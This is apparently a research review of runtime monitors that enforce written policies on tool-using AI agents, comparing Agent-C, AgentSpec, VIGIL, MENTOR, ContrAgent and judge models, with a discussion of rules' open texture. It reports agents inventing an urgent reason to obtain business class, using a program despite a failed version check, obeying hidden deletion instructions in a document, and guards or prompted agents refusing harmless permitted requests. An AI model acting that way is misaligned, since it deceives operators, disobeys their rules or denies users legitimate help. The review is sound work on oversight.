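On Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42% of the retail tasks with backtracking, writing 359 tokens per step, and 37% with re-prompting, writing 600. As printed, the re-prompting method sends the model the same prompt each time. A model set to give its most likely answer, as these were, will probably repeat the rejected call until the error message gives it new information.

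An After rule, such as R4, also needs a check at the end of the run. When the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the run may end there. If not, the run ends with an error marker. The proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally, so it does not cover an agent that never meets its obligation.

### Results on τ-bench

Guarded agents followed every encoded rule in every run. The table shows utility on ordinary tasks, which Kamath and colleagues define as the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and followed the rules. They tested the rival guards only with open-weight models.

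| Model and domain | No guard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 25.5% | 9.6% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 17.0% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 76.5% | – | – | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | – | – | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 71.0% | – | – | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | – | – | 42.8% |

The gains on closed models range from 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. Part of this comes from how utility is defined, because a run that breaks a rule counts as a failure even if the customer got a correct booking. Without a guard, GPT-5 broke a rule in 29% of the ordinary airline runs. Utility can therefore rise even if no more customers get what they asked for. Still, the guard clearly didn't severely impair the agents, and the gain for Qwen3-32B in retail is large.

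Across both domains, Agent-C's extra work increased the time Qwen3-32B took on an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480, or by 44%. With DynaGuard, which runs a second language model, the same model took 494 seconds.

### What 100% conformance means

Full conformance follows from Agent-C's design. Agent-C runs a call only if the encoded rules permit it, and conformance means that the finished trace satisfies those same rules, so any other result would point to a bug. The conformance figure doesn't show whether the rules match the policy.

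R2 is a good example, because Kamath and colleagues describe their formula for it as a faithful translation. The formula accepts a refund if it goes to the original payment method or if the payment method's identifier contains "gift_card". The policy requires any gift card used for a refund to be already in the customer's account, but the printed formula doesn't check that. A refund to a stranger's gift card would satisfy the formula, although the refund tool may have its own check.

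R3 has a different gap. Agent-C's trace leaves out the conversation, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool, action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. An agent that calls it without asking the customer also satisfies the rule, and its run would count towards the 100%.

The adversarial tests are better evidence because they don't rely on the formulas alone. For each task, the researchers listed by hand the calls that would do the harm. No guarded agent completed such a list, while unguarded Qwen3-14B did so in 23% of the retail attacks. But the same team wrote both the rules and the attacks, and the test set is small.

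### Choosing a response for each rule

Agent-C always responds in the same way. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, let the author of a rule choose the response. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and what to do if they hold. R2 could look like this:

```
rule @refund_destination
trigger refund
check !to_original_or_gift_card
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger can be an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task. There are four general responses:

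- stop the action
- ask the user to inspect it and decide
- have a language model reconsider it
- carry out a different action that the rule specifies

In the main example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, so the payment should go through without confirmation. If the recipient isn't a verified family member, the rule pauses the agent and asks the user to confirm. Asking the user suits risks that depend on facts only the user knows. Having a language model reconsider the action is a much weaker response, since the model may approve it.

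AgentSpec's grammar has no operator for time or order. A rule can still enforce R3 with a condition like "no approval since the last refund", but a programmer has to implement that condition in code. A temporal formula can express it directly with the operator "since".

Wang and colleagues report that hand-written rules stopped over 90% of unsafe runs by code-writing agents, all the hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, and every traffic violation in their driving scenarios. The checks took milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, identified 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. In the household tasks, 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous (precision), but they flagged only 71% of the hazardous actions (recall).

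Many of these hazards are visible in a single action, such as a command that deletes files. AgentSpec did less well on τ-bench, where rules depend on earlier calls. With Qwen3-32B, it raised conformance from 38% to 84% in retail and from 35% to 79% in airline. Kamath and colleagues wrote those AgentSpec rules, and it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from AgentSpec's language and how much from their encoding. For example, they mention that AgentSpec failed to enforce the limits on cancelling flights, but a programmer could presumably have added the missing condition.

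### Warning the agent or ending the run

AgentLTL lets us compare responses while the rules stay the same. Elkoussy and Perez ran their seven models under three settings:

- No enforcement: a program scores the trace afterwards.
- Block and warn: the program blocks a violating call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments.
- Soft block: the program blocks violating calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

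The score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If the shop gave R1, R2 and R3 a weight of 3 each and R4 a weight of 1, a conversation that broke only R4 would score 0.9, and one whose only violation was a refund to the wrong card would score 0.7. An average of 0.9 could mean that every conversation has a small fault or that a few have serious ones.

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
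|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning helped five models and slightly hurt the two that had scored highest without it. Elkoussy and Perez write that the soft block was the worst setting for four of the seven, but their figures show this only for Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi. Ending a run removes the agent's chance to recover and leaves undone any steps the procedure still required.

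The agent can override the block by asking twice, but the models rarely did, so the warning usually redirected them. However, nobody in these artificial workflows was pressing the agent to break a rule. A customer who wants his refund on a stranger's card will keep asking, so for R2 the shop needs a block that the agent cannot override.

### Using the score to train the agent

Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score as part of the reward in reinforcement learning, training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 examples. Compliance made up half of the reward, and a correct final answer and similarity to the correct trace each made up a quarter. This reward gives partial credit to a run that got most of the procedure right, unlike one that depends only on the final answer.

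On the full set of workflows, the model's average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. It made 9 tool calls per task instead of 50. On two kinds of workflow excluded from training, correct answers rose from 8% to 46%, so the model probably learned something about following procedures in general. Correct answers stayed at zero on one difficult kind, with branches inside nested loops.

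Because the reward had three parts and the researchers report no run that rewarded compliance alone, the results don't show how much the compliance score contributed. At a score of 0.775, the agent also still broke many rules. The shop would therefore still need a monitor, though this kind of training could reduce how often it has to intervene.

An error in the formula would now affect both training and monitoring. If the shop trained its agent with the standing-approval version of R3, the agent would receive full reward for refunding a second order without asking, and the monitor would allow the refund.

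### Finding the call at fault

VIGIL also uses a solver, but it can show the operator which call caused the problem. Li and colleagues turn each rule into a set of small conditions, one for each event in the trace. If the recorded facts contradict the rule, Z3 returns a smallest set of conditions that produces the contradiction. Each condition is labeled with the name of its event, so the system can identify the call to block and the step that should have come first.

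VIGIL's leading example is a program that finds moving objects in a car's video. An agent estimates how the camera moved, skips the required check of that estimate, and uses the estimate to compute the final result. The result passes its format check, and each call looks normal on its own. VIGIL blocks the call that uses the unchecked estimate because the rule contains a variable that links the estimate produced in one step to the estimate used in another.

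Li and colleagues compared four methods on 152 recorded runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without.

| Method | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 of 72 | 8 of 80 |
| Judge model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 48 of 72 | 5 of 80 |
| Progent, which sets permissions for each tool | 40 of 72 | 47 of 80 |
| AgentSpec | 34 of 72 | 12 of 80 |

The advantage nearly disappeared on AgentDojo, the collection of prompt-injection attacks, mostly because a single call reveals the violation. VIGIL had an F1 of 94.2%, compared with 94.1% for the judge model and 91.9% for AgentSpec. A company whose rules all resemble R2 would gain little from a monitor that keeps track of earlier calls.

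These figures measure detection on completed runs, so it is unknown what the agents would have done after a block. In live use, eight false alarms in 80 runs would mean interrupting one harmless run in ten. How much that matters depends on whether the agent can continue afterwards.

VIGIL also raised 44 alerts on 216 further runs with published agent instructions from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them as violations. One set of instructions required the agent to stop immediately if a Databricks program was older than a certain version. The version check didn't return the expected result, but the agent used the program anyway. Other cases exposed gaps in the instructions. For example, NVIDIA's set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed computing job, and the company acknowledged the problem.

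### Telling the agent what to do next

Anand and colleagues argue that blocking is not enough, because an agent that is told only that its call was blocked may keep proposing the same call. MENTOR therefore also gives the agent advice. It uses the specification to build a game between the agent and its environment, much like the one behind the traffic-light shield. For each state of the game, it marks which calls are unsafe and which bring the agent closer to meeting its obligations.

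Suppose an agent must book a trip from Toronto to Chicago. The company's manual requires a distance check before any booking, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. The agent tries to book a train without checking the distance. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the distance rule and supplies the full call the agent should make first, with both cities filled in. Later the agent requests business class, and the solver finds that "economy" is the permitted value. Without a shield, agents in these tests often invented an urgent reason to get business class.

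MENTOR also reminds the agent of unfinished obligations after calls it allows, and prevents the agent from stopping while any remain, up to a limit on the number of calls. With an open-weight model, it can also change the probabilities of the next token. It sets the probability to zero for tokens that can only lead to a forbidden tool, and raises it for tokens that lead towards a useful one. The increase grows each time the agent passes over the recommended call.

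Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. The table shows the results for two closed models with advice in the prompt. MANTRA is the researchers' own benchmark, and two of its four domains adapt rules from τ²-bench.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | GPT-5.4 mini, MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
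| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

MENTOR scores below Agent-C's 100%, largely because the two measures differ. The benchmark's own evaluator scores MENTOR, so a mistake in translation or labelling can lower its score, and so can an unfinished task. That kind of test is more informative for the shop's owner.

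A comparison of MENTOR with AgentSpec suggests that the advice itself helps. Anand and colleagues used their own translation loop to write AgentSpec's rules, so both systems started from similar constraints. On τ²-retail, the open-weight model Gemma 4 succeeded in all five attempts at 16% of tasks without a guard, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. MENTOR also used a language model to label tool outputs, while AgentSpec used fixed keywords, so advice may not explain the whole difference.

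A wrong specification is more dangerous when it is used to advise the agent, because recommending the wrong call can cause an action that nobody wanted, whereas blocking too much delays the customer. MENTOR is also unsuitable for the shop as it stands, since Anand and colleagues exclude tasks in which the agent has to talk to people. MENTOR can't recommend a tool call that would get a customer's approval.

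### Rules the agent learns from refusals

ContrAgent can block a call, redirect it to a safe alternative or pass it to a human. The agent receives the name of the rule, a short explanation and, where possible, the next step, such as checking the refund policy before issuing a refund.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, which covers procedures in seven areas of customer service and includes both permitted and forbidden tasks. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025.

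| Setting | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No policy and no guard | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

ContrAgent doesn't lengthen the agent's prompt, so the agent learned of a rule only when an action triggered it. An agent given the whole procedure in its prompt did worse because it refused many harmless requests, and this problem grew with the number of rules. On permitted tasks with ten or more rules, the prompted agent completed 18% and the agent with ContrAgent completed at least 77%. A current model would probably handle the long prompt better. The second language model blocked harmless calls so often that the agent was almost useless, and DynaGuard had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B in the retail test. ContrAgent added 0.135 seconds to a typical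 task, while the second model added 1.34 seconds.

The results for prompt injection warrant more caution. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs and checked which calls ContrAgent would have blocked. For GPT-4o, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 72.6% to 71.8%. But ContrAgent's list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task, and a company that doesn't know in advance whom its customers will want to pay has no such list.

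### The six systems side by side

Each row gives one representative result. AgentSpec's comes from the test by Kamath and colleagues.

| System | Rule language | Who writes the rules | When it intervenes | Response | Benchmark | Effect on compliance | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Five templates with database queries | Developers, or an LLM | While the model writes a call, or just after | Discards the call and has the model try again | τ-bench airline, GPT-5 | 71% to 100% by its own rules | 38% to 43%, compliant runs only |
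| AgentSpec | Trigger, conditions, response | Users, or an LLM | Before an action, after a change of state, or at the end | Stops, asks the user, asks an LLM, or substitutes an action | τ-bench retail, Qwen3-32B | 38% to 84% | 26% to 37%, compliant runs only |
| AgentLTL | Temporal logic with variables | A program, from correct traces | Before a call | Blocks and warns, or ends the run | Artificial workflows, seven models | Score rose for five models with warnings | Correct answers up 1.9 points on average with warnings |
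| VIGIL | Six temporal forms with variables | An LLM | Before a call; obligations at the end | Blocks and names the call at fault | 152 recorded runs | 69 of 72 violations found | Not measured |
| MENTOR | LTL and constraints on arguments | LLMs in a loop | While the model writes a call, or before it runs | Blocks and suggests the next call | τ²-airline, GPT-5.4 mini | 34% to 61% of tasks passed five times out of five | Part of the same figure |
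| ContrAgent | Temporal logic with assumptions and guarantees | An LLM, with human review | Before a call; also filters tool results | Blocks, redirects or escalates, with a reason | SOPBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% to 98% of forbidden tasks blocked | 91% to 90% of permitted tasks completed |

Readers can't rank the systems from the table, because nearly every row uses a different test and measure of success. In each direct comparison, one system's developers configured the rival systems.

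A guard can enforce rules without ruining the agent's work. Agents completed about as many tasks with Agent-C and ContrAgent as without them, or more, and most of the models tested with AgentLTL improved when they received a warning. A plausible reason is that most refusals in these tests are easy to remedy. For example, an agent that looked up an order too early can identify the customer, try again, and complete the task within the rules.

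### Agents that stay stuck

Some agents don't find the remedy. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, the share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 83% with ContrAgent. Xiao and colleagues found that the agent had received the explanation and could have tried again, but gave up. Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model, sometimes didn't act on the advice MENTOR put in its prompt. Changing the model's token probabilities raised its results on MANTRA from 5–20% to 30–60%.

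In other cases, no permitted sequence of calls can fulfil the request. Sophia Hernandez, one of Kamath and colleagues' adversarial customers, asked for a refund on someone else's order. Agent-C blocked the order lookup, and the agent eventually transferred her to a human, even though her script told her not to allow it. The guard worked as intended here, but only because the agent was allowed to make that transfer. The shop should make sure that its rules never stop the agent from explaining a refusal to the customer or transferring them to a human, because without these options an agent that can't fulfil a request can only keep trying.

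The timing of a block also matters. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run in the middle of a procedure can itself do harm. Suppose the shop's agent has cancelled a customer's order and is about to place the corrected one when it breaks a rule for the third time. If the monitor ends the run, the customer is left with no order. VIGIL suggests returning the agent's workspace to an earlier saved state and letting the agent plan again, which works for files in a sandbox but not for money that has left the shop's account. For a procedure like this one, the monitor would have to check the whole sequence before allowing the cancellation, or hand the half-finished case to a person who can complete it.

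## What a compiled check leaves out

The fifth premise is that the monitor blocks and allows the same actions the policy's author would have. A check can meet the other four premises and still fail this one. Suppose a man writes to the shop because a child next door has swallowed something from a parcel. The label has come off the bottle, and the poison centre needs the product's name, but he can read the order number on the box. The agent tries to look up the order, and the monitor blocks the call because nobody has identified the customer. The formula fits the policy sentence, the log is accurate and the block comes in time, but few shop owners would want the call blocked.

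### Agreement in both directions

A check preserves intent if it allows and blocks the same actions that the policy's author would in the cases that arise. It can fail by overblocking, which stops an action the author would have allowed, as in the poisoning case, or by underblocking, which lets through an action the author would have stopped. A figure for one means little without a figure for the other, because a monitor that blocks every refund never underblocks.

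Soundness and transparency describe only how the monitor relates to its formula, whereas intent preservation also depends on which cases come up. For example, if a formula is wrong only for customers who pay by cheque, the error does no harm in a shop that doesn't accept cheques.

The author's view could mean the ordinary meaning of her sentence, her purpose in writing it, or the opinion she would have about a case she never considered, and these can differ. R1's ordinary meaning forbids the lookup for the man with the bottle. Its purpose is presumably to keep strangers from reading customers' orders, and the name of a cleaning product reveals very little. If asked, the owner might want the agent to answer at once, or she might want an employee to decide, because a stalker could tell the same story to find out where somebody lives. Nobody can work out her answer from the sentence, and the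 rule's purpose narrows it down only a little.

R1 can also allow calls it should block. A stranger who knows Yusuf Rossi's name and zip code can pass the customer search, and the order lookup that follows then complies with the policy's wording even though it defeats the policy's purpose.

### Vehicles in the park

Careful drafting can't remove this problem completely, because of what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called "open texture" in the 1940s. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, summarises Waismann's argument that no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can foresee them all. Waismann imagined a creature that seems to be a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our rules for the word "cat" don't settle whether to call it a cat.

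More accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, according to *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle*. The word "late" in R5 is vague until the owner writes "up to 14 days". But if a flood then closes the returns desk for ten days, the limit doesn't specify how late to count a parcel that the courier couldn't deliver.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, discussed a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic can't decide those cases, because somebody has to classify the facts before a deduction can start. In a monitor, the labelling function classifies the facts, so an exact formula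 doesn't help with the debatable cases.

Hart also described a bad way of classifying. A judge notes that a typical vehicle normally runs on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. The judge then treats these three features as the definition in every context, and so has to ban an electric toy car and admit bicycles. A policy compiler does the same when it replaces "critical file" with a list of folders, except that it fixes the definition before any case has come up.

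Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objected to Hart that even the core of a rule depends on its purpose. In his example, residents want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet it isn't clear that the rule should keep this one out. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller presumably had little objection to Hart's penumbra, and used the truck to challenge the idea that language alone fixes a core.

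Another of Fuller's examples closely resembles a monitor's problem. A law makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. At 3 a.m. the police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. A monitor with a perfect sleep detector would fine the passenger and release the man with the blanket, but Fuller suggests that a judge faithful to the law might do the opposite. Better labelling would not help, because the detector already labels both people correctly.

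Fuller's explanation of the easy cases gives a useful test for compiling rules. We can ban a noisy car from the park without asking what the rule is for, because the car has to stay out whether the aim is quiet or safety. The shop can list the plausible purposes of R2 and check whether they all lead to the same result in the usual cases. R2 might exist to stop thieves or to keep the accounts simple, and a refund to a stranger's card is wrong under either purpose. But suppose Rossi's bank has closed his old card and confirms that a new one is his. A refund to the new card is harmless if R2 is meant to stop thieves, but still a nuisance if it is meant to keep the accounts simple. R2's formula blocks the refund whichever purpose the rule has.

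A literal reading may still be what the author wants. Hart noted that judges sometimes read a criminal law in its most obvious sense because they consider that fairer, even if it serves other values less well. The shop's owner may likewise prefer a refund rule that every customer can predict, and accept that it will occasionally be harsh.

The philosophical dispute is mostly about how often a case needs someone who knows the rule's purpose. A monitor also can't recognise such a case. In the poisoning example, only the man's message distinguishes the lookup from an ordinary early one, and R1's formula doesn't take that message into account.

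### Being reasonable about late returns

Applying R5 depends almost entirely on its purpose. The owner who writes "be reasonable about late returns" has chosen to postpone the decision until somebody knows the facts. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* reports that Hart considered open texture an advantage in legal rules because it lets people interpret them sensibly in situations their writers did not foresee. The owner gets this advantage only if somebody still interprets the rule when a case comes up.

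Under the compiled rule "accept returns up to 14 days late", a shop would refuse an unopened kettle that a customer sent back 16 days late because she was in hospital. It would accept a dress sent back three days late with make-up on the collar, even if this was the customer's eighth such return this year. Most owners would probably do the reverse. An exception for hospital stays would fix the first case, but the shop would still refuse a customer who was just as late because his street was flooded.

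An owner may still prefer the 14-day version to R5, because customers can plan around it and employees can't use it to favour their friends.

### How many rules a program can enforce

How much compiled checks leave out in practice depends on how many sentences in a real policy resemble R5 rather than R2. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct count, in three studies.

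In a review of 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents, 49 gave the agent no security or safety requirements, and 19 gave only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Together these make up 85% of the benchmarks. Another five were unclear, and the remaining seven stated verifiable requirements. Five of those seven set rules for the agent as a whole rather than for single tasks, and all five concern agents with a narrow job, such as selling airline tickets.

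A missing rule is hard to recover afterwards. Hong and colleagues tried to reconstruct policies from benchmarks' expected answers and found that the answers conflicted. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer counts as "qualified" in light of recent discussions. In another task, the agent should answer nearly the same question. No rule fits both expected answers, so no compiler could have preserved the benchmark authors' intent. Benchmarks may not resemble company policies, though, and a company with a written handbook has at least stated some of its rules.

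For the second study, Hong and colleagues examined three policies sentence by sentence and judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement. People wrote the policies in τ²-bench and CAR-bench, which tests in-car voice assistants. MedAgentBench, which tests agents that handle medical records, had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one with 88 rules. After they removed background information and requirements that the agent couldn't affect, these remained:

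| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by a program | Share of the enforceable ones that checks on single tool calls cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | – |

The policy that language models wrote lowers the average to 74%. For the two policies that people wrote, the share is 59 of 69, or 86%.

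Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). The other five, all in the medical policy, needed temporal logic or a system that tracks where information flows. This count may understate how common rules about order are, because it depends on how the requirements are classified. Hong and colleagues list "ask the user to confirm before cancelling a ticket" under user confirmation, although it has the same form as R3. When a company can change its tools, a programmer can often build the order into them, for example with a confirmation window that the cancelling tool opens. The tool then stores the single bit that R3's monitor needs as a variable. A company that controls its own tools may therefore need no special language for most of its policy.

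The 33 requirements that a program couldn't enforce fall into four kinds. Some concern tone, such as a medical assistant staying neutral. Others forbid invented information. Some set a procedure, such as an airline agent asking for the customer's details before the trip's details. The rest look precise but need common sense, such as a ban on offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

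Rewriting can make some of these enforceable. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". They call this a weaker rule, but it can be too strict as well as too permissive. It stops the agent from paying a customer who writes "what will you give me for this delay?", and it lets the agent mention compensation unprompted and wait for the customer to type the word. They leave engineers to weigh cost against remaining risk. The policy's author should also have a say, since the choice changes who gets paid.

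In this study, a requirement is "enforceable" if the researchers could plausibly write a check for it. They discussed borderline cases until they agreed on a label, and they wrote and tested code for most of the requirements. They did not ask the policies' authors whether the checks decided real cases correctly.

### Whether the checks got in the way

The third study gives some indirect evidence on that. Hong and colleagues compared agents' runs on the three benchmarks with and without the checks. In all runs, the full policy was in the prompt and a language model played the user.

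| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The checks reduced violations of these rules to zero by design, as with Agent-C. The completion rates are more informative, because each benchmark's creators defined success without these checks in mind. If the checks had blocked many actions that the tasks required, completion would have fallen. Completion rose in every case, though the gain for GPT-5 on τ²-bench is one task out of 50, and only the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are statistically significant. A separate MedAgentBench setup, in which the agent built its own web requests, reached 64% without checks,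 and the difference from 67% could be due to chance.

CAR-bench's own measure of whether the agent followed the policy, which relies partly on a judge model, rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This is modest evidence against underblocking, since the judge didn't use the researchers' code.

Hong and colleagues suggest a reason for the higher completion rates, based on the recorded runs. When a guarded agent attempts a forbidden call, it receives an error message that names the rule and can try something else, whereas an unguarded agent makes the call and ends with the wrong result.

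### A guard that blocked every write

Hong and colleagues wrote checks by hand for 23 of the 88 medical rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used language models to compile the same policy into Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for rules about who may do what. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules, Cedar's tools checked them for syntax errors and contradictions, and a judge model compared them with the policy text. Claude Opus 4.7 added more rules by copying restrictions from Hong and colleagues' software. Cedar doesn't store earlier calls, so a separate program reads the conversation and sets flags such as "the user has confirmed this write".

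Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs and counted how many of them Cedar would have blocked. A write here is a request that adds something to a medical record, such as a medication order. None of the 300 ordinary tasks is designed to provoke a violation.

| Recorded runs | Unsafe by Hong and colleagues' 23 checks | Blocked by Cedar | Blocked, among runs with a write |
|---|---|---|---|
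| Ordinary, agent builds its own web requests ("raw") | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary, specific tools | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary, specific tools with the 23 checks | 0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial, raw | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial, specific tools | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial, specific tools with the 23 checks | 0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

The paper interprets the high block rates as broad coverage of the policy. But it does not measure whether the agent could still do its job, and a single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 100% in the last column. The paper also describes its figures incorrectly in two places. It calls Cedar's rate consistently higher than the rate from the 23 checks, but Cedar's rate is lower in both raw rows. It also says Cedar can't block a run without a write, but 94 of the 173 runs Cedar blocked in the second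 row had no write.

Two rules fired 416 times each, more than any others. One requires the agent to restate who the patient is and get the user's confirmation before a write, and the other forbids any write the user hasn't confirmed. Both rules test the same flag, so their counts are equal and amount to one finding. In the raw runs, these are the only rules about writes that cover the agent's general-purpose writing tool, so the flag probably explains nearly all of the 89 blocked runs.

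The blocks may be correct. Hong and colleagues showed that agents often break rules in their prompt, so an agent may well have ordered a drug without asking anyone.

Alternatively, there may have been nobody to ask, as in the recorded attacks that contain no approvals. That explanation is weaker here because Hong and colleagues included a simulated user and gave it the patient details it needed to authorise a request.

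The flag may also have missed real confirmations. According to comments in the Cedar code, it becomes true when the agent has restated the patient's record number and date of birth and the user has confirmed in the latest turn. Under the rule's description, a name with either or both of these is enough. If the comments are accurate, an agent that restated only the name and date of birth would satisfy the policy but have every write blocked.

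When a recorded run is replayed, a single early mistake may be enough to count the run as blocked, even if the agent did nothing wrong in the end. For example, an agent might attempt a write too early, receive an error, ask the user and then try again.

| Explanation | What a doctor would find on reading the blocked writes | What would happen if the agent ran live with Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct enforcement | The agent didn't ask, or the user didn't agree | The agent asks after the first refusal, gets a yes and finishes |
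| No user to confirm | The agent had nobody to ask | Every write stays blocked |
| Overblocking | The user had clearly confirmed | Writes stay blocked after the user says yes |

Examining fifty blocked writes would be enough to show which explanation dominates. Mondl and colleagues could also check how many of the blocked runs had completed their task correctly by the benchmark's standard, and report how many times a check fired for each row of the table.

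Two other rules in the published code overblock more clearly. Under the policy, the agent should check whether a duplicate entry is intended, and it may retry a failed write if it can confirm that the first attempt had no effect. The compiled rules block intended duplicates and confirmed retries alike because, according to comments in the code, the recorded runs contain no event that could trigger the exceptions. The duplicate rule fired 89 times and the retry rule 173 times.

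The translator turned "Retrieve only what's needed" into a ban on searches for more than 50 records. According to the comments, legitimate searches in the recordings are usually for ten or fewer. Like Hart's bad judge, the translator took a feature of typical cases and made it the definition. The check stops a doctor who needs 60 blood-pressure readings from getting them in one search, and it lets an agent fetch 50 records that nobody needs.

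Two rules about urgency together prevent the agent from stating any priority on a routine referral. One, copied from Hong and colleagues' software, requires any priority stated in a referral or test order to be "stat", the medical term for "immediately". This rule fired 280 times. The other, from the policy, forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. The agent therefore has to leave the field empty, which satisfies both rules, so a contradiction check would not report the problem.

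Finally, one rule forbids any tool call when the last tool result was an error, and it fired 346 times. Under the policy, the agent should stop, report the failure and propose safe next steps. But if a refusal counts as an error, the rule also prevents the corrected second attempt that Hong and colleagues think made their guarded agents more successful. Mondl and colleagues warn more generally that overly narrow rules make agents so much less useful that developers switch the protection off entirely.

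### Leaving the policy in English

These examples strengthen the case for using a judge model instead of compiling the policy. A judge model can interpret "retrieve only what's needed" according to what this doctor needs for this patient. It can distinguish the man with the bottle from someone browsing another person's orders, and it can treat a hospital stay and a make-up stain differently. Nobody has to choose a formula for R3 or a number for R5. When the owner changes a sentence, the new rule applies immediately.

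DynaGuard works this way, and so does a product that Google released as a preview in November 2026. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a language model that examines each tool call before it runs. The model receives the company's rules in plain English, the conversation, the list of tools and the proposed call. The rules are "not translated to a special-purpose policy language". If the model denies the call, the agent gets a reason it can pass on to the user.

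The judge also compares each call with what the user asked for, which no fixed formula can do. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reports Google's example of an agent that reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete draft forecasts. The judge stops the call because the user hadn't asked for any deletion. A compiled check would stop it only if somebody had already written a rule about deleting drafts.

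Some people would go further and rely on the agent's own judgment, which leaves no separate check when a dishonest customer manages to influence that judgment. However, the agent already has the whole conversation and the policy, and explaining why R1 exists might work better than a ban. Stronger models also often break fewer rules, as GPT-5 did on τ²-bench compared with GPT-4o. If that trend continues, a monitor will have fewer violations to catch.

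A judge model has a milder form of this weakness. It is a separate model with a narrower task, but it still reads the customer's story. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Pogorelec, acknowledges that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model, and recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them. The judge also doesn't examine streamed responses. Alamdari and colleagues found that judges lose track of events in long traces. Judges can also overblock as badly as a poor formula, as DynaGuard seems to have done on the retail tasks.

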